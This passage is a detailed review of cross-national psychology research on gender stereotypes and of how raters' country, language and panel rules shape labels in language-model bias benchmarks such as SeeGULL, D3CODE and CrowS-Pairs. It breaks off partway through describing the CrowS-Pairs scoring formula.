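Williams and Best found that Pakistan was the least typical country when they correlated each country's 300 scores with every other country's. Japan was the least typical when they compared countries on broader themes, such as how strong or nurturing the adjectives were.

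The 1999 analysis shows where the two countries differ from the average. It uses a common scheme in psychology that describes personality by five traits. Student judges had rated how strongly each adjective expresses each trait, from 1 to 5, and Williams and colleagues averaged these ratings separately for the male and the female adjectives. The table gives the male average minus the female average, so a negative number means that the female stereotype has more of the trait.

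| Trait | All 25 countries | Pakistan | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +0.30 | +0.42 | +0.70 |
| Agreeableness | −0.36 | +0.03 | +0.49 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.54 | +0.45 | +0.87 |
| Emotional stability | +0.32 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Openness to experience | +0.32 | +0.43 | +0.60 |

Williams and colleagues emphasise how similar the stereotypes are across countries, which is reasonable for four of the five traits. The exception is agreeableness, which is close to what people mean when they call women warm. It is the only trait on which the female stereotype generally scores higher than the male one, but in Pakistan the female stereotype did not score higher, and in Japan students gave the more agreeable adjectives to men.

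Japanese men score higher on all five traits, all of which are desirable, so the result may have less to do with warmth than with students in Japan assigning the more flattering words to men. The method also has a weakness, because the judges rated English adjectives, for a master's thesis at Wake Forest University in North Carolina. Their ratings don't account for whether the Japanese word for "mild" or "dependent" sounds better or worse than the English one.

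### Whether men get the traits a society values

The Japanese exception may be part of a general rule. *Men as cultural ideals* (Cuddy, Wolf and colleagues, 2015) proposes that people see men as having more of whatever traits their society values most, because men have higher status than women in virtually every country and people tend to credit high-status groups with those traits. Psychologists often divide societies into individualistic ones such as the United States, which value independence and personal goals, and collectivistic ones such as South Korea, which value duty and ties to the group. If the proposal is right, Americans should see men as more independent than women, while Koreans should see men as more devoted to others.

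In the first two of their four studies, which used different measures, Americans rated men as less collectivistic than women, while Koreans rated men as more collectivistic. Many psychologists had regarded gender stereotypes on this dimension as universal.

The third study addressed the concern that Koreans and Americans differ in many ways besides their values. Cuddy and colleagues recruited bicultural Korean Americans. Some answered in English about Americans, and they rated men as less collectivistic than women. Others answered in Korean about Koreans, and their ratings didn't show this difference. An earlier version of the paper, *Men as Cultural Ideals* (2014), made a stronger claim about this experiment, that participants answering in Korean rated men as more interdependent than women. Because the language and the people described changed together, the study can't separate the effect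 of speaking Korean from that of thinking about Koreans. Either way, the same rater can report different stereotypes depending on how the question is put.

In their fourth study, Cuddy and colleagues went back to the Williams and Best scores for 26 nations. Students in more collectivistic nations associated men more with collectivistic traits and less with individualistic ones.

A third factor that differs between Korea and the United States could explain all of this. An experiment in the 2014 version tests cause and effect more directly. American students were told that their university valued either ambition or sociability above all, and they then rated a male student higher on that trait. However, a rating of one student at one university is much narrower than a national stereotype, and the four published studies do not include this experiment.

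### What people think men and women should be like

Kosakowska-Berezecka, Sawicki and colleagues tested the proposal on a much larger scale in *Does Culture Moderate Gender Stereotypes?* (2024). They criticised the fourth study for relying on old national averages whose reliability nobody can check, because the students' individual answers no longer exist. They also thought Cuddy and colleagues had studied the wrong kind of stereotype. People may think of men as overbearing and women as shrill without admiring either, so a society's ideals should show more clearly in prescriptive stereotypes (how men and women should be) than in descriptive ones (how they are). This is reasonable, but it changes the claim somewhat. Cuddy and colleagues had argued that people see men as *having* the valued traits, which could be true even if everyone wanted both sexes to have them.

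The new data came from 27,391 students in 62 countries, surveyed in 2019 and early 2020. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how desirable each trait is for a man and for a woman "in your society". Eight of the traits were self-directed (agency), such as "confident", "courageous" and "independent", and eight were other-directed (communion), such as "warm", "supportive" and "helpful to others". Kosakowska-Berezecka and colleagues compared the answers with each country's score on an index by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which runs from 0 (most collectivistic) to 100 (most individualistic).

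The results supported half of the proposal. In more individualistic countries, students thought their society expected less communion of men (standardised coefficient −0.11). A country one standard deviation more individualistic than another scored about a ninth of a standard deviation lower on this measure, after adjustments for national income and the students' age and sex. The coefficient for communion in women was 0.08, in the opposite direction. The coefficients for agency were not distinguishable from zero, at −0.03 for men and −0.02 for women.

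The failure on agency does not clearly refute the hypothesis, because most of the eight agentic traits concern competence, and Cuddy and colleagues had found no effect for competence either. They had found one only for more narrowly individualistic traits, such as being self-focused. Perhaps people in every society want men to be capable. The manuscript's list of individualism scores also seems to contain a mistake. It gives Canada a score of 23, far below Brazil, and Colombia a score of 33, although the text gives Colombia 13. If the analysis used those numbers, they may have obscured a weak relationship a little further.

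National averages show how loose the relationship is. These six countries come from the same survey:

| Country | Individualism | Agency, for men / for women | Communion, for men / for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 6.08 / 5.12 | 5.12 / 6.04 |
| France | 71 | 5.90 / 5.78 | 5.77 / 5.76 |
| Japan | 46 | 5.80 / 5.30 | 5.86 / 5.89 |
| Brazil | 38 | 6.37 / 4.79 | 4.56 / 5.91 |
| Turkey | 37 | 6.10 / 4.15 | 5.29 / 6.08 |
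| Armenia | 22 | 6.07 / 5.44 | 5.45 / 5.41 |

Comparing men with women within a country is safer than comparing a rating of 5.5 in one country with a 5.5 in another, because the researchers showed that the scale works the same way for both sexes but did not show that students in different countries use its numbers the same way.

Brazil has the largest difference in communion of all 62 countries, although the theory predicts a small one for a fairly collectivistic society. France is individualistic and has almost no difference. Kosakowska-Berezecka and colleagues conclude that no country reverses the stereotype, not even the most collectivistic. The averages for men are slightly higher in Armenia, China and France, but by 0.04 at most, so it seems fairer to call these ties. Japan again looks unusual. Its students rated communion and agency as equally desirable in men, which fits the older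 Japanese data, in which men appeared agreeable.

The difference in agency appears in every country studied, but its size ranges from 0.12 points in France to 1.95 in Turkey. American students, at 0.96, are close to the average. Their ratings would be a poor guide to those in France or Turkey, even though all three countries agree on the direction.

### Equality and the strength of the rules

In *Harder Won and Easier Lost?*, Bosson, Wilkerson and colleagues (2022) used nearly the same set of students but looked at gender equality instead of individualism as a possible explanation for the variation. They tested the idea that manhood is a status men have to keep earning, so the rules for men are stricter. If so, people should find agency in men more desirable than communion in women, and mind weakness in men more than dominance in women.

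The first of these double standards was larger in countries with less gender equality and lower human development. In the sister study, for example, Iran's national averages were 6.55 for agency in men and 5.84 for communion in women. Iran scores 0.584 on the World Economic Forum's index of gender equality. In Norway, which scores 0.842, communion in women averaged higher (6.05) than agency in men (5.75).

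The results were different for traits that people should *not* have. Bosson and colleagues concluded that the rules against weakness in men and dominance in women appear to be universal, and that the double standard between them does not depend on how equal a country is. *How women and men should (not) be* (Sczesny and Nater, 2025) casts some doubt on that universality. It found that people in the United States, Turkey, India and Ghana thought women should not be dominant or demanding, but it found no trait that people in Switzerland and Sweden ruled out for women. Bosson and colleagues' sample also included Swiss and Swedish students. The two results may differ because of who answered or how each team distinguished an undesirable trait from a forbidden one. American raters would probably mark "women shouldn't be bossy" as a stereotype readily, but it is uncertain whether Swedish raters would.

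Both analyses rely on asking students what is desirable in their society. This measures awareness of these rules, although Bosson and colleagues write of people endorsing them. Women reported more traditional expectations of both sexes than men did, so the proportion of women in a rater pool can affect the result even within one country. In these samples, it ranged from 26% in Czechia to 88% in Finland.

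### Stereotypes and who does which work

The main rival to the explanation from values is social role theory, which the psychologist Alice Eagly and her colleagues developed. According to the theory, if most nurses and stay-at-home parents are women, people see women being caring and conclude that women are caring people. They rarely consider that a nurse's job requires that behavior. Stereotypes should therefore be stronger in societies where women's and men's jobs differ more.

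A study by Christa Nater, David Miller, Eagly and Sabine Sczesny, which their universities publicised in January 2026, tests this across countries and over time. In 2023 the researchers repeated a 1995 Gallup poll of 22 nations and extended it to 40. More than 25,000 people answered in all. According to the University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society*, most respondents in every nation saw men as more agentic and women as more communal. Respondents in most nations saw women and men as equal in competence, which covers qualities such as intelligence and creativity.

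The strength of these beliefs varied with the division of labour. The belief that women are more communal was more common in nations where women are concentrated in care and service jobs, and the belief that women and men are equally competent was more common where more women earn degrees. The universities' accounts give the direction of these relationships but not their size, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation the theory explains.

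One awkward result in Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* is that people in nations where women hold more political power saw women as more communal, but not as more agentic. The researchers suggest this is because women in government tend to run departments for families and children rather than finance or defence. This may well be true, but the theory could explain either outcome by describing the jobs differently, so testing it requires a separate measure of how communal each office is.

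Role theory better explains another apparent paradox. A study of 66 nations measured how strongly people associate science with men, both in their stated opinions and in how quickly they paired scientific words with male ones. Northwestern University's *Gender science stereotypes persist across the world* (2015) reports that the association was often strong in Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway, which do well on measures of equality such as women's seats in parliament. Scandinavian nations generally had stronger stereotypes than the United States. David Miller, who took part in both studies, found that this made sense given who studied science in those countries. A country's overall equality is therefore a poor guide to how strongly its people hold any particular stereotype.

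Several other stereotypes are also stronger in richer countries. *Gender differences in body dissatisfaction* (2026) reports this for the association of women with family and men with careers, and for associations between women and beauty in word embeddings. Across 25 countries, the association between women and the word "sexy" was also stronger in richer ones. Napp (2023) similarly compared embeddings trained on text from more than 70 countries. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the same kind of tool and wanted to remove the stereotypes that these studies use to compare countries.

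### Seventy years in one country

Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effects of roles from those of values, since countries such as Turkey and France differ in both, as well as in religion, language and wealth. Studying change within one country helps somewhat. Eagly, Nater and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed*, collected 16 opinion polls of American adults from 1946 to 2018, with 30,093 respondents in total. The polls asked whether a trait was truer of women, truer of men, or equally true of both. Unlike the students in the Williams and Best project, respondents gave their own opinions, so the polls measure whether people endorse the stereotypes.

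Competence changed the most. In 1946, 25% of Americans thought the sexes equally competent, and in 2018, 70% did. Among those who did see a difference in intelligence, the share who favoured women rose from 34% to 65%. Communion went the other way and became more one-sided. Of the people who saw a difference, 54% thought women the more communal sex in 1946, 83% in 1989 and 97% in 2018. The belief that men are more agentic showed no significant change. (Kosakowska-Berezecka and colleagues cite this study for a decline in men's advantage in agency, which it did not find.)

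The rise from 54% to 97% somewhat overstates the change. The 1946 poll measured communion by asking who is more polite, more unselfish and better at handling people, whereas the 2018 poll asked who is more affectionate, compassionate, sensitive and emotional, traits that Americans see as more feminine. The trend in communion remains without the polls from the 1940s and 1950, but it is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the switch from in-person interviews to telephone and then online polls. The trend in competence held in every such check.

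The figures on intelligence also show that a score like that of Williams and Best can hide how many people see no difference between women and men. In 2018, according to Eagly's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), 86% of Americans thought women and men equally intelligent, 9% thought women were more intelligent, and 5% thought men were. The formula for $M\%$ leaves out the 86% and gives a score of 36, just short of the cut-off for a female stereotype.

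Role theory fits this history fairly well. The share of American women in the labour force rose from 32% in 1950 to 57% in 2018, and women overtook men in university degrees, which would explain the change in beliefs about competence. Many of the new jobs were in teaching, health care and other services, where people could see women being helpful. Men still hold most positions of authority, so there was less reason for beliefs about agency to change. A theory based on values fits less well, because it requires Americans to have changed their minds about the worth of intelligence, and there is little reason to think they did.

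Both theories can be right. Role theory explains why women are seen as the warmer sex nearly everywhere, and why the strength of that belief varies. It explains less well why Koreans rated men as more collectivistic. Part of the reason may be that collectivism is different from warmth. A man who puts his family's name or his employer before himself is collectivistic, but he need not be gentle or affectionate. If so, values can change some of the traits that people ascribe to men, while the division of labour maintains the rest of the pattern. Some findings fit neither theory easily. Guimond and colleagues, for example, point out that women and men *describe themselves* most differently in Western countries, where role theory would predict the smallest differences.

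Cause and effect may also run in both directions, as Eagly acknowledges. Beliefs about women's warmth follow from the jobs women do, and they also steer women towards those jobs. In the Northwestern release she says that gender stereotypes "are not fiction". This is fair about where stereotypes come from, but it does not answer Haslanger's objection that such generalisations suggest something about women's nature.

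### Students, nations and missing words

Most of these results come from university students, who are younger and better educated than most people in their countries, and probably less typical of the population in Pakistan or Ghana than in Canada. The opinion polls are a useful check because they reached the general public and still found stereotypes in the same direction in every nation. They don't establish how strong the stereotypes are outside universities, because they measured people's own beliefs, while the student surveys mostly measured what people think their society believes.

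The choice of words also affects the results. The 300 adjectives come from an American personality test. A list made in one country can show whether people elsewhere share the stereotypes it covers, but it can't reveal any that it has no words for. The 62-country survey used traits from earlier research, much of it American, and Kosakowska-Berezecka and colleagues analysed only traits that had already proved comparable across countries. They could hardly have compared the countries without this screening, but it favours traits that people everywhere understand in the same way, so it probably makes countries look a little more alike than they are.

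Cross-national studies also often treat each nation as one culture. The 62-country survey counts England, Wales and Northern Ireland as three countries but gives them the same British individualism score, and it represents all of India with 317 students. Differences between countries accounted for only 7% of the variation in how much more agency students expected of men than of women, and 5% of the variation in the corresponding gap for communion. The rest was disagreement among students in the same country, plus noise. The American polls also show differences within one country, with Black respondents more likely than White ones to ascribe agency and intelligence to women. A country's average can still be meaningful because individual differences cancel out over hundreds of people, but they may not cancel out over only ten, the number of raters who judged each word pair in 2016.

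This research differs most from tests of language models in what people judge. Psychologists mostly ask about broad traits, whereas a benchmark is more likely to ask about a nurse, a secretary or a game of softball. Societies that agree women are warm may still disagree about a particular job. *Data From the NeFeLaE Project* (2026) contains ratings of 56 occupations by French and Brazilian adults, on a scale where 50 is neutral and lower numbers are more masculine. Both groups rated surgeons and shoemakers as clearly masculine. But the French rated cooks at 35 and pastry chefs at 41, while the Brazilians rated them at 64 and 72. Riders were neutral in France, at 48, and strongly masculine in Brazil, at 15. A model that always called the cook "she" would therefore match the stereotype in Brazil but contradict it in France.

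## What happens when people in different places judge the same items

The French and Brazilian ratings of cooks came from psychology research. Researchers who build tests for language models have also had people in different places judge the same material. The largest of these studies concern nationality and offensiveness. The studies of gender are smaller, and in most of them the raters differ in other ways besides location, such as language and schooling.

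### National stereotypes, judged at home and from abroad

In *SeeGULL*, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) looked for stereotypes beyond those Western researchers already knew. They gave language models a few known examples and had them generate more, which produced 80,977 pairs of a group and an attribute, such as "Italian" and "gangsters". Many of the pairs were noise, so three raters living in the region concerned judged each of the most distinctive ones. They were told to report whether society holds the opinion, not whether they agreed with it, so this is a clear test of awareness. At least one rater recognised a stereotype in 7,750 of the nationality pairs, but all three did so in only 1,171.

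For every region except North America, a second set of three raters judged pairs from the same list. These raters identified with a group from the region but lived in North America. Jha and colleagues counted a stereotype as known to a set if at least two of its three raters marked it. At least 10% of the stereotypes were known only to the raters in North America, and at least 10% were known to both sets. The researchers report only these lower bounds, not an overall percentage.

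Some individual results make sense. All three raters in North America marked the idea that Indians smell bad as a stereotype, and none of the three in the region did. People are more likely to hear insults about migrants in the places migrants move to. Two of the three raters in the region recognised a stereotype of Japanese people as greedy, but nobody in North America did.

With so few raters, though, chance alone will produce many disagreements. Suppose 80% of a population would call a pair a stereotype. A panel of three people drawn from it has a 90% chance of producing at least two votes for that label, so two such panels will label the pair differently about 19% of the time. If only half the population recognises the stereotype, they will disagree half the time. A figure of "at least 10%" could therefore appear even if location made no difference. A second panel from the same region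 would have shown how much of the disagreement was due to chance.

The raters described as "living in the region" all lived in India for South Asia, in Turkey for the Middle East, and in Kenya for sub-Saharan Africa. The "local" raters who did not recognise the stereotype that Sri Lankans are good at cricket were therefore living in India. Jha and colleagues also collected ratings of how offensive each attribute is, but they give those raters' location as North America in the main text and India in the appendix.

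*SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 20 languages. Three people in the relevant country judged each pair in their own language. Portuguese, Spanish and Bengali each had raters in two countries, which allows comparisons between countries that share a language. Raters in Portugal and Brazil both judged 1,138 of the Portuguese pairs. At least two of the three raters marked 45.4% of these as stereotypes in Portugal, compared with 74.6% in Brazil. All three Brazilian raters marked the association of Colombians with party-going as a stereotype, but only one of the three in Portugal did.

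Random noise in single votes can't explain a 29-point gap over so many pairs. The gap could come from a few raters' habits, if the same people judged long stretches of the list and some ticked "stereotype" more readily than others. Even so, it is better evidence than anything in the first study that people who share a language can know different stereotypes.

Both datasets cover stereotypes about where people come from, so they can't show how much raters' location affects their ratings of gender stereotypes. The second dataset includes gender only through grammar. In Portuguese and Spanish, the word for a person from a place can have a masculine and a feminine form. Bhutani and colleagues found that the feminine forms were associated more with words about beauty, and the masculine forms with words such as "warrior" and "brave".

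### Ratings of offensiveness in 21 countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited a much larger group of raters, 4,309 people in 21 countries, and grouped the countries into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments, mostly from social media, on a five-step scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Five of the 40 were harmless sentences that served as an attention check. At least three people from every region rated each of the study's 4,554 social media comments.

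Rating offensiveness is different from recognising a stereotype. A rater may know that people around her think of nurses as female without finding the idea offensive, and obscenities can offend her even if they contain no stereotype. She also rates offensiveness by her own reaction, whereas saying whether a stereotype is common means reporting what other people think.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of this experiment, gives the regional averages. They were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and in the group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80). The scale apparently runs from 0 to 4, so the scores are low and the differences modest. But 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differed by more than chance would explain.

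Davani and colleagues checked whether other factors could explain the differences between regions. The differences remained when they adjusted for the raters' age, gender and self-ranked social status, one at a time. The differences were somewhat smaller among the half of participants who had received a definition of extremely offensive language, but they did not disappear, so different understandings of the word "offensive" can't fully explain them. The raters in China gave unusually low scores, averaging below 0.6, and more than two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half of the raters in every other country. The regional differences remained when the raters in China were excluded.

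No adjustment can fully correct for how participants were selected. Everyone had to report a high level of English. This kept the language constant, but it selected a less typical group in Brazil and Egypt, where fluent English is much less common than in Australia. The Egyptians in the study may resemble Australians more than most Egyptians do, in which case the true differences could be larger than the study found.

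A person's location predicted little about their ratings. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation, differences between countries for 2.9%, and differences between regions for 0.7%. Agreement was low within regions, at 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and only slightly lower between people in different regions, at 0.09 to 0.11.

Moral values explained part of the disagreement. Participants filled in a questionnaire on six kinds of moral concern, including care, the concern to avoid hurting others. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. A country's average care score had no statistically clear effect.

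Small differences in averages can still change the label on a borderline comment. One comment about transgender athletes and students complained that "this is what feminism gets you". Most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while most raters in the other four regions, including Western Europe, did not. Culture doesn't obviously explain this split, which groups Egypt with Canada and Germany with Nigeria. Davani and colleagues picked this example because it divided the regions most evenly, and with as few as three raters per region, some of the 4,554 comments would divide this way by chance.

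### Two groups of raters in India

Researchers at Microsoft Research India and their colleagues have used the same method of rating gender bias with two very different groups of Indians. The raters in the first study, *Fifty Shades of Bias* (Hada, Seth and colleagues, 2023), were 20 people from the lab, 12 men and 8 women. All came from India, spoke English with native proficiency and had at least an undergraduate degree.

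They judged 1,000 English sentences that the language model GPT-3.5 had written. In one, a man enters an office confidently while a woman hesitates at the door. The raters saw four sentences at a time and picked the one most biased against a gender and the one least biased. This method, called best-worst scaling, collects information quickly. If a rater calls sentence A the most biased and D the least, then A ranks above B, C and D, while B and C both rank above D. Two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, and only B and C remain unranked. Each sentence's score is

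$$\frac{\text{times chosen as most biased}-\text{times chosen as least biased}}{\text{times judged}},$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and which Hada and colleagues then rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Each sentence received between 16 and 24 judgements. To check how stable the scores were, the researchers repeatedly split the judgements into two random halves and calculated scores from each half. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.86, so another group of similar people would probably rank the sentences in much the same order.

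However, the scores only rank the sentences. Raters must pick the most and least biased of four sentences, even if they find all four harmless or all four appalling. Raters in two countries could therefore produce identical scores even if those in one country objected to far more of the sentences.

The second study, *Akal Badi ya Bias* (Hada, Diddee and colleagues, 2024), used the method with 15 women in Kannauj, a district of the northern state of Uttar Pradesh. Two-thirds of them came from households earning less than about $144 a month, and a third had not passed the tenth grade. The sentences again came from GPT-3.5, but this time translators put them into Hindi. After a two-hour training session by video, each woman had 261 sets of four sentences to judge.

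Agreement between the women was about 0.08, which the researchers interpret as random answering. Excluding answers that took under 30 seconds raised it only to 0.11. In 30% of cases a woman chose the same sentence as both the most and the least biased, so many of them can't have understood the task. Most said in interviews that they had not understood the training. Some had trouble with the video connection, and others found the formal Hindi of the sentences difficult.

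The sentences were a large part of the problem. Native speakers who reviewed them found about 30% unsuitable for rural India. Some had no clear meaning in Hindi, such as one about a country discovering new land. Others mentioned cowboys, dating, Thanksgiving or mowing the lawn. A woman who has never heard of a bachelorette party has no basis for judging whether a sentence about one is more biased than another sentence.

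The 0.86 and the 0.08 can't be compared directly, because the first measures how stable the scores are after averaging many judgements and the second measures agreement between individual answers. The groups also read different sentences and differed in class, schooling, language, training and sex, any of which could have mattered. These results therefore don't establish that educated Indians share a view of gender bias and poor rural women do not. The second study shows that a task that works for office staff can fail completely with other people in the same country. A researcher who sees only low agreement might discard such raters as careless, which would leave the pool weighted even more towards educated people.

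A workshop in the same project went better. Fourteen women aged 18 to 24 met in Lucknow, the state capital, to work out what gender bias means. Most were studying for a degree and had attended earlier events on gender. Hindi has no word for "bias" in the English sense, and the usual substitutes mean discrimination, favouritism or exclusion. In one exercise the women made up stories about two frogs. They tended to describe the female frog as afraid, weak or unsure and the male as brave or curious, though some called him stupid or said he cared only about looking courageous.

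The women then acted out scenes between men and women. About three-quarters of the pairs chose to show equality. The others warned the audience that they were showing how their parents or neighbours would behave, which separated knowing a stereotype from endorsing it. By the end, the group was too tired to agree on a definition of gender bias, but it had come up with more than 80 example sentences.

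### India, Kenya and Nigeria

*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) presents a gender dataset of 9,600 YouTube comments, 3,200 each from channels associated with India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three raters in each country first decided whether a comment referred to gender and, if it did, whether it treated gender negatively, positively or neutrally.

Each panel labelled only its own country's comments, so the results can show how well the three people in each country agreed, but not whether Kenyans and Nigerians would judge the same comment differently. On the combined label, agreement was 0.77 in India, 0.72 in Kenya and 0.47 in Nigeria, on a scale from 0 to 1.

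The Nigerian raters often agreed that a comment was about gender but disagreed on how it treated gender. This happened with 306 comments, compared with 42 in Kenya and 14 in India. Koch and colleagues say that some raters may read phrases such as "man must hustle" and *nwanyi oma* (Igbo for "good woman") as praise or description, and others as a stereotype. Some of the disagreement may have a simpler cause, because the Nigerian raters reported knowing English, Hausa and Yoruba but not Igbo, which appears in about 7% of the Nigerian comments. They could use translation tools, but these may well miss the tone of a compliment.

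The raters also followed written guidelines, which were the same in all three countries, rather than their own standards. Under these guidelines, "He's the man of the house" is negative because it enforces a gender role, and flattering remarks that put women in their place are always negative. Many people in each country would probably call the first remark an ordinary description. The local raters contributed their knowledge of slang and context, but the researchers had already decided what counts as harmful. High agreement in India therefore shows that three young, university-educated people applied the rules consistently, but it is weak evidence of what Indians in general think of the comments.

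Koch and colleagues also trained a small program to imitate the raters. When trained on comments from all three countries, it scored 0.67 out of 1 at telling negative, positive and neutral comments apart. When trained on two countries and tested on the third, it scored 0.47, so labelled comments from one country are a poor guide to comments from another. The languages and topics also differed between countries, so the lower score doesn't show that the raters had different values.

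The studies differ in what they hold constant:

| Study | Same items in different countries | Same language | Mainly about gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Yes | Yes, English | No |
| Bhutani and colleagues | Yes, for three languages | Yes | No |
| Davani and colleagues | Yes | Yes, English | No |
| Hada and colleagues, office staff | No, India only | English | Yes |
| Hada and colleagues, rural women | No, India only | Hindi | Yes |
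| Koch and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

Some of the studies separate the effect of country from that of language, but none of those is mainly about gender. None of the six holds class constant by design, though the offensiveness study adjusts for how participants see their own status. That study also comes closest to testing the effect of instructions, since only half of its participants received a definition. The best direct comparisons of gender ratings still come from psychology, such as the comparison of French and Brazilian ratings of occupations, but even there the raters answered in different languages.

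Researchers can vary the language within one country. For the Bangladeshi test described in *BanglaBBQ* (2026), one group of local students judged the items in English and another judged them in Bangla. Both groups had to answer as most people in Bangladeshi society would, which is a better question about awareness than the one on the 2016 form. But any difference between the English and Bangla judgments could come from the students rather than the language. Having the same bilingual students judge some items in both languages would have helped separate the two.

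### Differences that have nothing to do with borders

Two people from the same pool can also notice different things. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), researchers read raters' comments on potentially harmful images. White women remarked on stereotypes about professions associated with women, and one objected that "a secretary does not have to be a woman". The researchers did not find this theme among Black and East Asian women. Because raters chose what to comment on, the other women may have noticed the same thing but not thought it worth writing down. But if a test relies on raters to volunteer problems, its results will depend on what those raters tend to mention.

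In a survey reported in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), people who labelled texts for sexism also varied considerably in their political attitudes, including on a scale of hostility towards efforts to improve women's position. On average, they leaned towards the hostile end of that scale. Their nationality alone would not have revealed this.

Differences between women and men raise the question of whose associations a model picks up. Petreski and Hashim (2022), in *Word embeddings are biased. But whose bias are they reflecting?*, compared an English word embedding trained on Google News with a large word association game, in which participants saw a cue word and replied with the first three words that came to mind. Petreski and Hashim used the answers of 37,645 people aged about 24 to 47 and measured how far each person's replies were from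 the cue words in the embedding.

Men's replies were slightly closer to the embedding than women's, at an average distance of 0.2588 compared with 0.2620. Petreski and Hashim conclude that the embedding represents a male-centred view of the world. The difference is statistically reliable because the sample is so large, but it is tiny, at about 6% of the usual spread between individuals. If we picked one man and one woman at random, the man's replies would be closer about 52% of the time.

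In many cases, the measure also has little to do with worldview. Petreski and Hashim give the example of a man who answered "farther" to the cue "further". Those words are close together in any sensible embedding, so a person who tends to answer with synonyms will score as closer to the embedding whatever he thinks about women. The participants also differed in education and native language, and the study did not control for either. Petreski and Hashim call it preliminary, which seems right. It suggests that an embedding may match some English speakers better than others, but it can't show that the embedding contains men's stereotypes.

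### How votes become labels

A benchmark usually needs a yes or no for each item, so its makers have to turn divided opinions into a single label. An invented example shows how much then depends on the pool. Suppose that 80% of potential raters in one country would call a certain item a stereotype, and 30% in another country would. The researchers pick ten raters at random and label the item a stereotype if at least five say so, as the 2016 study said it did. If a share $p$ of the pool would say yes, the probability of that label is

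$$P(\text{label})=\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{10-k}.$$

The formula adds the chances of getting exactly five votes, exactly six, and so on up to ten. It gives 0.99 for the first country and 0.15 for the second. For a mixed panel with five raters from each country, the probability is 0.77, which takes a slightly longer calculation because the two halves have different values of $p$.

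| Rule | All from the first country | All from the second | Half from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 votes out of 10 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 6 votes out of 10 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 50 votes out of 100 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | 0.90 |

Requiring one more vote barely changes the result in the first country, but it makes the mixed panel about equally likely to keep or reject the item. Stricter rules remove more doubtful items but also more familiar ones. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), a recent test of models in several languages, keeps an item only if all three raters choose the same label. Under that rule, the item in our example, a stereotype that four in five people in the first country recognise, would survive with a probability of 0.51 there and 0.03 in the second country.

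The 0.15 for the second country is sampling error. Most people there would not call the item a stereotype, but a panel of ten will sometimes happen to include five who would. More raters fix this. The typical error in the share of yes votes is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of raters. In the second country it is about 14 percentage points with ten raters, 5 with a hundred and 1.4 with a thousand. With a hundred raters, the chance of the wrong label almost vanishes.

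Adding raters from one country does not make the panel represent another. As $n$ grows, the share of yes votes approaches the share in the population the raters come from. A thousand raters from the first country will give a figure very close to 80%, which is an excellent estimate for that country and a bad one for the second. If someone applies the panel's label elsewhere, a large panel is more misleading than a small one, because results from panels of ten will at least vary, while panels of a thousand will give nearly the same wrong answer each time.

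Mixing the countries does not solve the problem either. With equal numbers from each, 55% of the votes will be yes in the long run, so a large panel will almost always call the item a stereotype. If only 30% of the raters come from the first country, the long-run share is 45% and a large panel will almost always reach the opposite decision. The change happens when the first country supplies 40% of the raters, since

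$$0.4\times 0.8+0.6\times 0.3=0.5.$$

Whoever sets each country's share of the panel therefore decides the label. Researchers could defend weighting countries equally, by population, or by the number of people who use the model.

The same arithmetic applies to city graduates and rural women within one country. A pool recruited through an office or an English-language website will produce the graduates' label, however large the pool is. Assuming that raters are selected at random is optimistic. Koch and colleagues found their nine raters through professional networks. Three of them labelled all 3,200 comments from each country, so adding comments would not have made the raters more typical of Kenya or Nigeria.

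Some researchers propose keeping the disagreement instead of settling it by majority vote. Jha and colleagues publish every rater's answer, so users of their data can pick a threshold of one, two or three raters. A user in Sri Lanka can raise or lower the threshold, but the regional answers about Sri Lankans will still come from people in India.

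## What is lost when an American bias test is used in another country

Writing a bias test from scratch is slow, so researchers outside the United States often translate an American one and decide which items still make sense. Their records of what they kept, changed and threw out help show how well American stereotypes apply elsewhere. But often a few translators made these decisions alone, and people in different places can judge the same item differently.

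### CrowS-Pairs

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of English sentences, which other teams have since adapted for several countries. The writers were people in the United States hired through Mechanical Turk, the website that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. They each wrote a sentence that expressed or contradicted a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, then copied it and changed only the words that identify the group. In one pair, the first sentence describes a discovery as one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist, and the second replaces "female" with "male". The benchmark covers nine kinds of bias, and 262 of the pairs are about gender.

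Five other workers checked each pair. The writer counted as a sixth vote, and a pair needed three votes, so it could be included with the support of only two of its five checkers. The checks removed 490 of the 2,000 pairs, and the researchers dropped two more.

The test belongs to an earlier period of the field. It suits models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, better than it suits chatbots. Let $M$ be the words that identify the group and $u_1,\dots,u_n$ the words that both sentences share. The model hides each shared word in turn and estimates its probability from all the others:

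$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P\left(u_i \mid \text{the other shared words},\, M\right).$$

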